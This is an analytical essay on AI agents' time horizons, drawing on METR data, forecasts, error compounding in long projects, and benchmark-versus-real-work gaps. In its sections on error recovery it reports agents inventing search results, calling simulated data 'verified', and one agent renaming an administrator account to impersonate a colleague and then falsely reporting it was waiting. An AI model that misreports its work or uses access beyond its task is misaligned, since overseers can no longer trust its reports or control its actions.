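Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. If models had improved by equal steps of difficulty each year, their horizons would have risen quickly through that range and then slowed down. Instead, horizons doubled steadily, so the growth rate was constant when measured in task length but increased after 30 minutes when measured in difficulty. The two measures lead to different forecasts beyond 30 hours.

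Forecasters can predict a date from a regular trend in task hours even if the steps in that trend don't represent equal increases in difficulty. The prediction works as long as the trend continues, but without equal steps there is less reason to expect it to continue at task lengths nobody has measured.

METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. An agent with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. An agent with a 1,000-hour horizon could therefore still need a lot of supervision. Whether it could finish a programme alone also depends on how its errors build up from one task to the next.

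### How the forecasts have turned out

Despite these doubts, projecting the trend has worked fairly well so far, at least compared with the forecasts of people who departed from it. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours, and the same chance that it would be above about 40.

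Within weeks Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon. In the two and a half months between the two releases, the horizon went through more than half of the doublings that Cotra had expected by December. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In early March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

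Cotra may have raised her forecast too far. In April, Lee wrote that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right, the time horizon near the end of 2026 is above Cotra's January median but within her original range, and well short of 100 hours.

Other experts' forecasts have been both too low and too high. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to two. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, was too high. According to Naam, its fast-takeoff chart showed AI completing months-long software tasks by now. The group has since revised its forecasts.

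A simple projection would have done better than most of these. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. Projected one year ahead, that horizon grows to 19 hours with the 196-day doubling time, 37 hours with the 131-day one and 91 hours with the 89-day one. Todd's estimate matches the middle figure almost exactly, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because his estimate depends on METR's earlier measurements. The three projections differ by a factor of nearly five after only a year, so a forecaster still had to use judgement to choose the right doubling time.

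This record is a reason to take the dates for one-month and six-month horizons seriously for software tasks like METR's. Someone planning safeguards for 2028 shouldn't assume that agents will still be limited to tasks of a few days. The evidence for the 20,000-hour date is much weaker. The one-year check covered fewer than three doublings, while 20,000 hours, a year's work for ten people, is nine doublings away, and the scale may stop being meaningful long before then.

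## How errors build up over a long project

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the top of Todd's estimate, should complete about half of the tasks that take a person one working week. A project of 1,000 hours, or six months of one person's work, is 25 times as long. METR has no tasks close to that length, so any estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the project depends on which curve the forecaster extends. Plausible curves give estimates from about 13% to 3 in 100 million.

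### The half-life model

The lowest answer comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes of human working time. Its chance of success then falls with the length of the task in the same way that a radioactive sample decays over time:

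p(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

The 50% horizon, T50, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours succeeds at 50% of 40-hour tasks, 25% of 80-hour tasks and 12.5% of 120-hour tasks.

Ord expects this pattern because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through this week's work, and next week's is just as hard, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. Dividing the two weeks into eighty hourly tasks instead of two weekly ones gives the same answer. The model would also explain why 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at the same pace, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

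The horizon at any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon (13 hours for the 40-hour agent), the 90% horizon about a seventh (6 hours) and the 99% horizon about a seventieth (35 minutes). Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 3.6 months, the lag is a little under two years.

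### How well the ratio holds up

If Ord's model were exactly right, every agent's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. METR's figures are all lower than that:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min | 10% |

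The first three rows use METR's original suite, TH1. Ord gives the first, and tdo (2025) collected the next two in *tdko's Shortform*. Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its ratio is therefore at most 25%, so the ratio isn't simply shrinking as models improve.

Ord thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% was close enough to 32% for noise to explain the difference. Noise is a less plausible explanation for Opus 4.6's 10%, although some of the shortfall comes from the way METR fits its curves. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry's correction for noisy task lengths raises the ratio to about 17%. Removing the model's few failures on very short tasks raises it to nearly 25%, but both figures are still below 32%.

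OpenAI's estimated success rates on its own research tasks also fall more slowly with task length than a constant half-life would predict. Under a constant half-life, doubling the task length squares the success rate, so October's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to 21% for tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's estimate is 35%. For March, the same rule gives 5%, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 13%.

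People depart from the model even further. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so with a constant failure rate they should have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper says 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) They completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also suggested that the result may arise because METR's data combine people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, so the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than any one person's would.

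Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. His Weibull curve adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^κ)

This is the half-life model when κ is 1, but when κ is lower, the chance of failing in the next hour falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every AI model he tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

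Less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the failure rate probably isn't constant, because κ was below 1 for every model. But a κ below 1 doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord's point about mixed groups also applies to tasks: if some are riskier per hour than others, the average failure rate across them will fall over time even if the rate within each task is constant.

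### Three curves at 1,000 hours

The next table gives the 40-hour agent's chance of success under three models: Ord's original model, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, and the logistic curve that METR uses, with k = 1.

| Curve | 10-hour task | 30-hour task | 1,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 84% | 59% | 3 in 100 million |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 74% | 56% | 0.8% |
| Logistic, k = 1 | 80% | 57% | 4% |

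In the last column, a thousand hours is 25 half-lives, and 2^(−25) is about 3 in 100 million. For the Weibull curve, 25^0.6 is 6.9, and 2^(−6.9) is 0.8%. The logistic curve gives 1/(1 + 25), or just under 4%.

At 30 hours, the length of the longest task in TH1.1, the three curves are within four percentage points of each other. Telling 56% from 59% with any confidence would require several hundred different tasks of about that length, but TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others. He concluded that nobody has enough data on long tasks to say which is right.

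Setting k at 1 is a reasonable middle choice, but the estimated chance of success depends on k. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope for METR's original data that corresponds to a k of about 0.87 and a 6% chance of success at 1,000 hours. The shallower slope that METR fitted for Opus 4.6 would give 13%.

These differences would matter a great deal to someone who could restart the whole project after each failure. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 18 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Under the half-life model, reaching those odds would take about 23 million attempts. So we can't tell from a 40-hour horizon whether an agent can do a 1,000-hour project.

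### Checking the work and trying again

All of these curves model the project as a single attempt that an agent either completes or fails. Most people running a six-month project would instead split it into stages, check each stage, and redo the ones that went wrong.

Take a library that wants to move its catalogue to a new computer system. Suppose the job divides cleanly into 25 stages of 40 hours, and the agent has a 50% chance at each. With one attempt per stage, the chance that all 25 succeed is again 3 in 100 million. Now allow up to five attempts at each stage, and assume that somebody or something notices every failure and restores the catalogue before the next attempt. A stage fails only if all five attempts fail:

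chance that a stage succeeds = 1 − (1/2)^5 = 31/32, or about 97%

chance that all 25 succeed = (31/32)^25, or about 45%

The agent's chance of success has gone from practically zero to nearly one half, even though the agent hasn't improved. The extra work is modest, since a stage needs about two attempts on average. With ten attempts allowed, the chance would be 98%.

The result changes sharply if the checks miss some failures. Suppose they catch 80%. Each attempt then has a 50% chance of success, a 40% chance of a failure that the checks catch, and a 10% chance of a failure that passes as finished work. The agent gets another attempt only in the second case:

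chance that a stage succeeds = 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴), or about 82%

chance that all 25 succeed = 0.825^25, or about 0.8%

Even unlimited extra attempts would now raise the chance of success only to 1%, because most of the failed projects contain a stage that everyone wrongly believes is finished.

The next table compares the effects of better checking and a longer horizon, still with five attempts per stage. An agent with an 80-hour half-life has a 71% chance of success on each attempt at a 40-hour stage, and one with a 160-hour half-life has an 84% chance.

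| 50% horizon | Failures noticed | Chance that all 25 stages succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | none | 3 in 100 million |
| 40 hours | 80% | 0.8% |
| 40 hours | 95% | 16% |
| 40 hours | all | 45% |
| 80 hours | 80% | 13% |
| 160 hours | 80% | 40% |

Catching 95% of failures instead of 80% helps slightly more than doubling the horizon would, and catching all of them helps more than quadrupling it would. In a project that someone can divide and check, noticing and undoing mistakes therefore matters more than the horizon. METR's figure reflects an agent's ability to fix its own mistakes before handing in a task, but it doesn't measure how many of the remaining mistakes a later check would catch.

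If the checks caught every failure but also raised false alarms on a fifth of the good work, the 45% would fall to 13%, although allowing more attempts would make up for that.

### How often agents catch their own mistakes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. It examines 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together, mostly on questions that required searching the web, and looks for the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the main group of 88 runs, that mistake typically came 18% of the way through. The most common kind of mistake, at 42%, was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

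In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run ended, but in nearly nine out of ten of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false assumption, so the problem came back in another form.

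Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs. Setting the exact terms of the task at the start could have done so in 67%, checking assumptions against the outside world before acting on them in 43%, and automated tests in only 21%. Returning the agents to a saved state from just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agents would have repeated the mistake because the fault was in the plan or the instructions.

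These results probably make agents look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their sample excludes any run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. The study is better evidence of how mistakes go uncorrected than of how often they do. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and no human checked a sample of its judgements, though the step it chose was within one step of earlier human labels in 59% of cases. Nobody reran the agents to see whether the proposed checks would have worked. The runs were also short, many of them only about ten steps long.

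In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks and similarly concluded that success depends more on noticing and recovering from failure than on the quality of each step. They say it is useful to start by assuming that errors are independent and accumulate steadily, but that the evidence doesn't confirm this. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses weren't clearly related to how full the model's working memory was.

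Having a model check its own work is a weak safeguard. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison in which the strongest of three models corrected 17% of its own errors without outside help, while a much weaker one corrected 27%. One explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Using different checkers works better than using copies of the same one. Three different monitors detected 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors with the same computing power.

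Even in software, where checking is easiest, tests miss a lot. On SWE-bench, nearly 30% of the fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the human programmer's fix. Some of those differences may be harmless. But if 30% of the accepted stages in the library project were wrong, all 25 would be right in only about one project in 7,500. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has also found in its research work that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

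### When trying again doesn't work

The 45% figure also assumes that each new attempt at a stage has the same 50% chance of success as the last. But among METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always passed about a third and always failed another third. Suppose the library's stages followed that pattern, with even odds on the remaining third. With five attempts and perfect checking, each stage would then have a 66% chance of success on average. All 25 stages would succeed about 3 times in 100,000, even though the average success rate for a single attempt would still be 50%.

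Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a small test by the publication VentureBeat that shows the same pattern. VentureBeat planted five faults in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each of four AI models three attempts at every fault. All four models fixed the simplest fault every time. The hardest fault combined two errors that hid each other, and all twelve attempts to fix it failed, so retrying did not help.

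Correlated failures can also improve the odds of finishing a project. If all 25 stages are the same kind of work, an agent that can do the first can probably do the rest. Suppose the split into thirds applies to whole projects instead of single stages. A third of projects would then succeed at the first attempt, a third would have the 45% chance, and a third would fail, for an overall success rate of about 48%. The agent's average success rate per stage is the same as when the split applies to single stages, so the difference between 48% and 3 in 100,000 comes entirely from how the hard stages are spread across projects. A project that combines many unrelated kinds of work is more likely to contain at least one stage that the agent can't do, however many times it tries.

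Some failures can't be undone even if they are noticed at once, such as when the agent deletes the library's only copy of its loan records. In the calculation, such a failure has the same effect as one that nobody notices, because either one ends the project's chance of success. If checks caught every failure, but one in ten of those failures did permanent damage, the 45% would drop to 6%. METR's tasks provide little evidence about this risk. METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, in a list of differences from real work that Witkin quotes.

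Restoring a saved copy of the agent's work doesn't undo what the agent has done to other people's systems. Wang and colleagues retell a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed the administrator's account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have left the account with the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also warn that a restored agent may repeat an action, such as making a payment.

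Feedback can also arrive too late to be much use. It may be a month before the library's readers report that some books have vanished from the catalogue. Slow feedback makes agents harder to train because, according to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success takes a long time to confirm. It also removes much of the benefit of speed. An agent running day and night at four times human pace would finish all 25 stages in about ten days, long before the first complaint, and would have built every later stage on the mistake. Waiting a month for readers' reports after each stage would prevent that, but the ten-day job would then take about two years.

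## From self-contained software tasks to ordinary professional work

The library's chance of finishing its project depended mostly on how many failures its checks caught. METR avoids the problem of catching failures by choosing tasks that a program can score. Few jobs come with such a program, and jobs differ from METR's tasks in other ways too. Premise 3 of the alarming argument, that an agent with a horizon of several months can carry out a project of that length, holds only if those differences are small.

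### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues named five differences between METR's tasks and ordinary professional work in 2025, and Witkin quotes their list in his criticism of METR. One is that METR's tasks are scored automatically, so METR has to fix the form of the answer in advance and avoid anything that calls for a value judgement. This probably raises agents' scores, since developers train them heavily on problems that a computer can check. It occasionally lowers them, when an agent fails for putting a correct answer in a format that a manager would have accepted.

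None of the tasks involved other people or other agents. Kwa and colleagues expected coordinating or competing with others to make tasks harder. In the library, for example, two branches might have to agree on how to list a book's author. But colleagues can also help, and an agent taking METR's tests has to guess at things that a librarian could tell it in a minute.

Few of the tasks limit the resources an agent can use. It can rerun a slow program many times, whereas an employee with a budget would have to decide which runs were worth paying for. Few tasks penalize a single mistake either, although irreversible mistakes can sharply reduce the chance of finishing a long project. METR's environments also hardly change unless the agent changes them. In a working library, readers keep borrowing books during the move, so a copy of the loan records made on Monday is out of date by Tuesday.

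Most of these differences should make METR's horizons longer than horizons for real work, but the list doesn't show how much longer. Kwa and colleagues therefore broke the differences down into 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the agent has to look for information. They gave a score out of 16 to every task that takes a person a minute or more. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

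Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. The 30% figure is out of date, because the best of those models had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues also found that success on the messier tasks had been rising about as fast as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness lowers agents' performance without slowing their progress. But no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, so the results can't show how agents would do on a task that scored 12.

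### The newcomer's two hours

A two-hour task on METR's scale takes a newcomer to the project two hours. Someone who has worked on the project for years already knows which file matters and what went wrong the last time somebody changed it.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the code matters by using real problems in METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider 7 to 24 minutes, and a 40-hour horizon would correspond to roughly two to eight hours of an insider's work.

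Which measure to use depends on whom the agent would replace. For a new project with newly hired staff, METR's measure, which is based on newcomers' times, is about right for the first weeks. After a few months the staff are insiders, and much of the remaining work depends on what they have learned. An agent that can't retain that knowledge between tasks would still be working as a newcomer.

How long a task takes people also depends on the help they get. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to unusual machine-learning problems, uses a language model's estimate of how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI. METR let some of its testers use language models on its machine-learning research tasks, which probably made them faster and so shortened the horizons it reported.

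Witkin objects that METR paid its testers by the hour, at $50 to $100, which rewards slow work. The bonuses partly offset this. Everyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on the task, and the fastest person also got the full rate times that average. If a task averaged four hours and paid $100 an hour, the fastest tester, finishing in two hours, would earn $800, while one who succeeded in eight hours would earn $1,000. Working slowly pays more per task but far less per hour ($125 against $400), so it makes sense only for someone who has no better use for the extra time. If testers did work slowly, METR's horizons would be too long.

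He also worries that models had already seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, and by his count nearly two-thirds of the HCAST tasks METR used carry some risk of this. METR's later check without the public tasks suggests that memorised answers had little effect on the overall trend, although the large drop for Claude Opus 4.6 in that check is harder to dismiss.

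### Horizons in other fields

In its 2025 comparison across domains, METR found that models' horizons on mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming ranged from about 50 minutes to a little over three hours, similar to those on its own tasks, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter but growing at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling every 20 months.

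The 40-to-100-fold gap between software and operating a computer by sight is five to seven doublings. If horizons in both fields double every 3.6 months, computer use stays about two years behind software. If computer use takes 20 months per doubling, the delay grows. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a single figure for "AI's time horizon" leaves out most of what someone would need to know to plan a project involving several kinds of work.

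Even this comparison relied on tests whose answers a computer can check. Two tests from late 2026 come closer to office work. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which covers eleven fields and puts the model in a simulated workplace, usually for up to eight hours. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance task, the model joins a private equity fund that is buying most of a snack company and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Older tests of professional work put all the necessary details in the prompt, which removes much of what makes the job slow.

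The 12% isn't an upper bound on what the models can do, because safety filters lowered some models' scores on biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to SemiAnalysis. A low score in those fields may reflect refusals, so we can infer little from it about what the same model could do with its filters removed.

ShellBench tests AI agents on personal errands that involve cluttered emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that even the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three of its tries. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in nearly 80% of attempts. A person could do these errands in an afternoon, and the same models do far longer programming tasks. Scores also changed with the software around the model. One of Meta's models scored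 56% in one setup and 38% in another, which is another reason not to treat a poor result as the limit of what a model can do.

### Work that a program can't score

METR's scoring programs can also overstate a model's performance. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, then scored the results both with automated tests and by having a person review the code. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its code was ready to use. The versions that passed still needed 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the whole task. The usual faults were missing tests, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain.

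More recent agents have the same trouble, though less severely. *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. Small repairs like these are also far from the whole job. Halving the success rate can cut the horizon by much more than half, so a horizon is very sensitive to who marks the work. On METR's curve for the hypothetical agent with a 4-hour horizon, halving every success rate would cut the 50% horizon to a few seconds, because the agent would then succeed half the time only at tasks it had previously been almost certain to pass.

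Lee points out that colleagues may disagree about whether some finished tasks were done well. Kinniment and colleagues included work of this sort in November 2026, when they asked models to design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models had still improved over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Presumably a design can be competent without being one METR would want to use.

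In another task, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. Neither task gives a result in hours, so neither can go on the chart. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the models' weakness and welcomed the attempt to measure it.

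*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a Princeton-led team's test of agents on full research projects. The team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed these reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them based on poor or made-up data, and they abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. When the agents' own AI reviewers found faults, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

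The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But more time would not have fixed the failures, since the agents stopped with hours to spare. The agents had to decide what work to do, and a horizon measures how much work an agent can do after someone else has made that decision.

Marcus attributes the difference to tools such as code interpreters and checkers. He thinks much of the recent progress comes from these tools, which help most where something can verify the answer, as in programming and mathematics. METR largely agrees that its figures don't transfer automatically to other work. It says in its FAQ that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do every two-hour intellectual task, and that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. They differ in how much they expect from the trend.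 Marcus sees no evidence yet of a step towards broad ability, whereas METR has found horizons growing exponentially in several other fields.

METR's *expenditure horizon*, introduced in mid-2026, measures agents in money rather than by whether they pass or fail. It is the budget at which an agent and a person get the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though this figure is very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of a person's time at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. The contestants METR interviewed said they had spent most of their hours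 on ideas that didn't work, and the agents in the Princeton study gave up too soon at this part of the work.

### What OpenAI measured on its own research

AI companies can see how agents do on work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI put its agents' success rate in October 2026 at 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 13%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length:

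| Work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar gives the August to October figures for the broad categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions and training environments. All eight kinds of work are within AI research, where one would expect agents to do well, yet success varies threefold. It would probably vary more across a project that draws on many fields.

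Researchers at OpenAI still value the agents highly. The typical researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Agents that fail half the time are evidently very useful to people who can spot the failures. So a low success rate on real work is poor evidence that an agent would make little difference to a project.

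The method behind these figures has some weaknesses. According to OpenAI's first report, from September 2026, an AI classifier read the records of agents' work, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and these were probably messier than average. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI describes the successes in its November report as ones that agents achieved on their own.

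### Is the real horizon only minutes long?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, draws a much stronger conclusion from OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He says the charts are wrong about what AI can do now, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

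Naam converts the longer figures in this comparison from a general capability score, using the rule of thumb behind Todd's estimate, so they are not METR measurements. Comparing the companies' figures with the 4 hours that Claude Mythos Preview reached on METR's own tasks would reduce the ratios to 27 and 15. That comparison is a little unfair to Naam, because the models in use by October were newer.

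Most of the remaining gap may come from the difference in speed between newcomers and insiders. Naam acknowledges this difference, which he says people had put at up to tenfold, and replies that his gaps are much larger. But dividing them by ten leaves 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google, or about two doublings. The ratios fall to about 2 with the 18-fold difference at the top of Kwa and colleagues' range, and to 7 and 8 with the fivefold difference at the bottom. Whether this adjustment applies depends on whose time the companies were estimating. OpenAI says only that it is the time a human would take, and a classifier reading the records of an OpenAI project might well have estimated the time for an experienced colleague. METR staff's estimates of task lengths are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and nobody has published a comparable check of the classifier.

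Unclear requests also lower the measured time horizon, especially at high success rates. Suppose 15% of requests are too vague or impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the reasonable ones, and it could do that only on very short tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for such requests and for faulty tools. Whether to make this correction depends on the question being asked. It gives a better estimate of the agent's skill, but vague requests are part of ordinary work, and a good employee would ask what the manager meant.

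The companies also had no control over which tasks people gave to agents. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Success rates would rise without any progress in the models if researchers learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly, while real progress would be hidden if they delegated harder work. For example, an agent that succeeds at 79% of easier tasks and 25% of harder ones has an overall success rate of 52% when its work is split evenly between them. If users raised the share of harder tasks to three quarters, the overall rate would drop to 39% with no change in the agent. Some work also never reaches the agents. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

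This mixture makes an 80% horizon for a whole company hard to interpret. In OpenAI's table, the success rate doesn't quite reach 80% for any kind of work and is below 40% for several, so the combined rate can reach 80% only where tasks are very short. A company-wide horizon would be misleading if, for example, the agents had a horizon of hours for monitoring training runs but only a few minutes for writing inference code.

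### A fixed gap or a slower trend

If agents' time horizons are always shorter on real work by the same factor, Naam's gap only pushes back the projected dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. He concedes that exponential growth soon makes up even a hundredfold difference. His more serious claim is that real-work horizons are growing more slowly, in which case the delay would keep growing.

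OpenAI's success rates allow a rough test. The next table shows the results of fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at something like METR's pace. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is 14 to 18 times as long as the October figure, and Kwa and colleagues' contractors were up to 18 times slower than insiders, so familiarity with the work could account for the whole gap at 50% success. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which supports Naam's claim. (It also matches his 16 minutes, but that is partly luck, because he had corrected OpenAI's data upwards.)

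These results come from two success rates in each of two months, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. A change in which tasks researchers delegated could have produced the same pattern. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't confirm the trend.

If the pattern is real, it supports Marcus's complaint that a 50% success rate is little guide to reliability. He considers unreliability the main problem with this kind of AI. METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% success have followed very similar trends on its tasks, and it expects the same at higher success rates. OpenAI's research may be an exception, perhaps because real work keeps producing odd cases in which an agent fails no matter how short the task is.

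At five months per doubling, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would reach 1,000 hours in a little under four years, but at 19 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would take more than 18 years. Both dates are very uncertain. The earlier one is more relevant to work where people or programs can easily check results and try again, because an agent that succeeds half the time may be good enough. If mistakes have serious consequences or go unnoticed for months, the agent has to be right the first time, so the slower growth of the 80% horizon is more relevant.

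## Running an operation for weeks: people, money and supplies

METR's tasks and OpenAI's research jobs begin after somebody has decided what needs doing. On a project of several months, someone has to keep deciding. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sorts jobs by "work persistence". A software repair has low persistence because it ends when the agent hands over code that passes its tests. Running a café has high persistence because each delivery leads to another order, and a complaint next week can reopen something that seemed finished today. An agent running the café has to keep track of which duties are still open, even through days of waiting.

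### What managing adds

Managing a programme adds at least seven jobs to doing its tasks. The table compares them with METR's TH1.1 suite.

| Management job | Does TH1.1 test it? |
|---|---|
| Putting dependent work in order | Yes, within a single task of up to 30 hours |
| Budgeting | Barely, because few tasks limit what the agent can use |
| Negotiating | No, because the tasks involve no other people or agents |
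| Waiting for suppliers | No, because hardly anything changes unless the agent changes it |
| Keeping records | Partly: a long task may need notes, but nobody needs them afterwards |
| Noticing that a plan has failed | Partly: the evidence is usually an error message or a test result |
| Changing the plan | Partly: the agent can switch methods, but the goal stays fixed |

METR's machine-learning research problems come closest to testing budgeting, but as Wang and colleagues point out, they give the agent a fixed amount of time, up to eight hours. Even the open-ended tasks that METR has described from TH2, such as designing an AI evaluation, end when the agent delivers the work.

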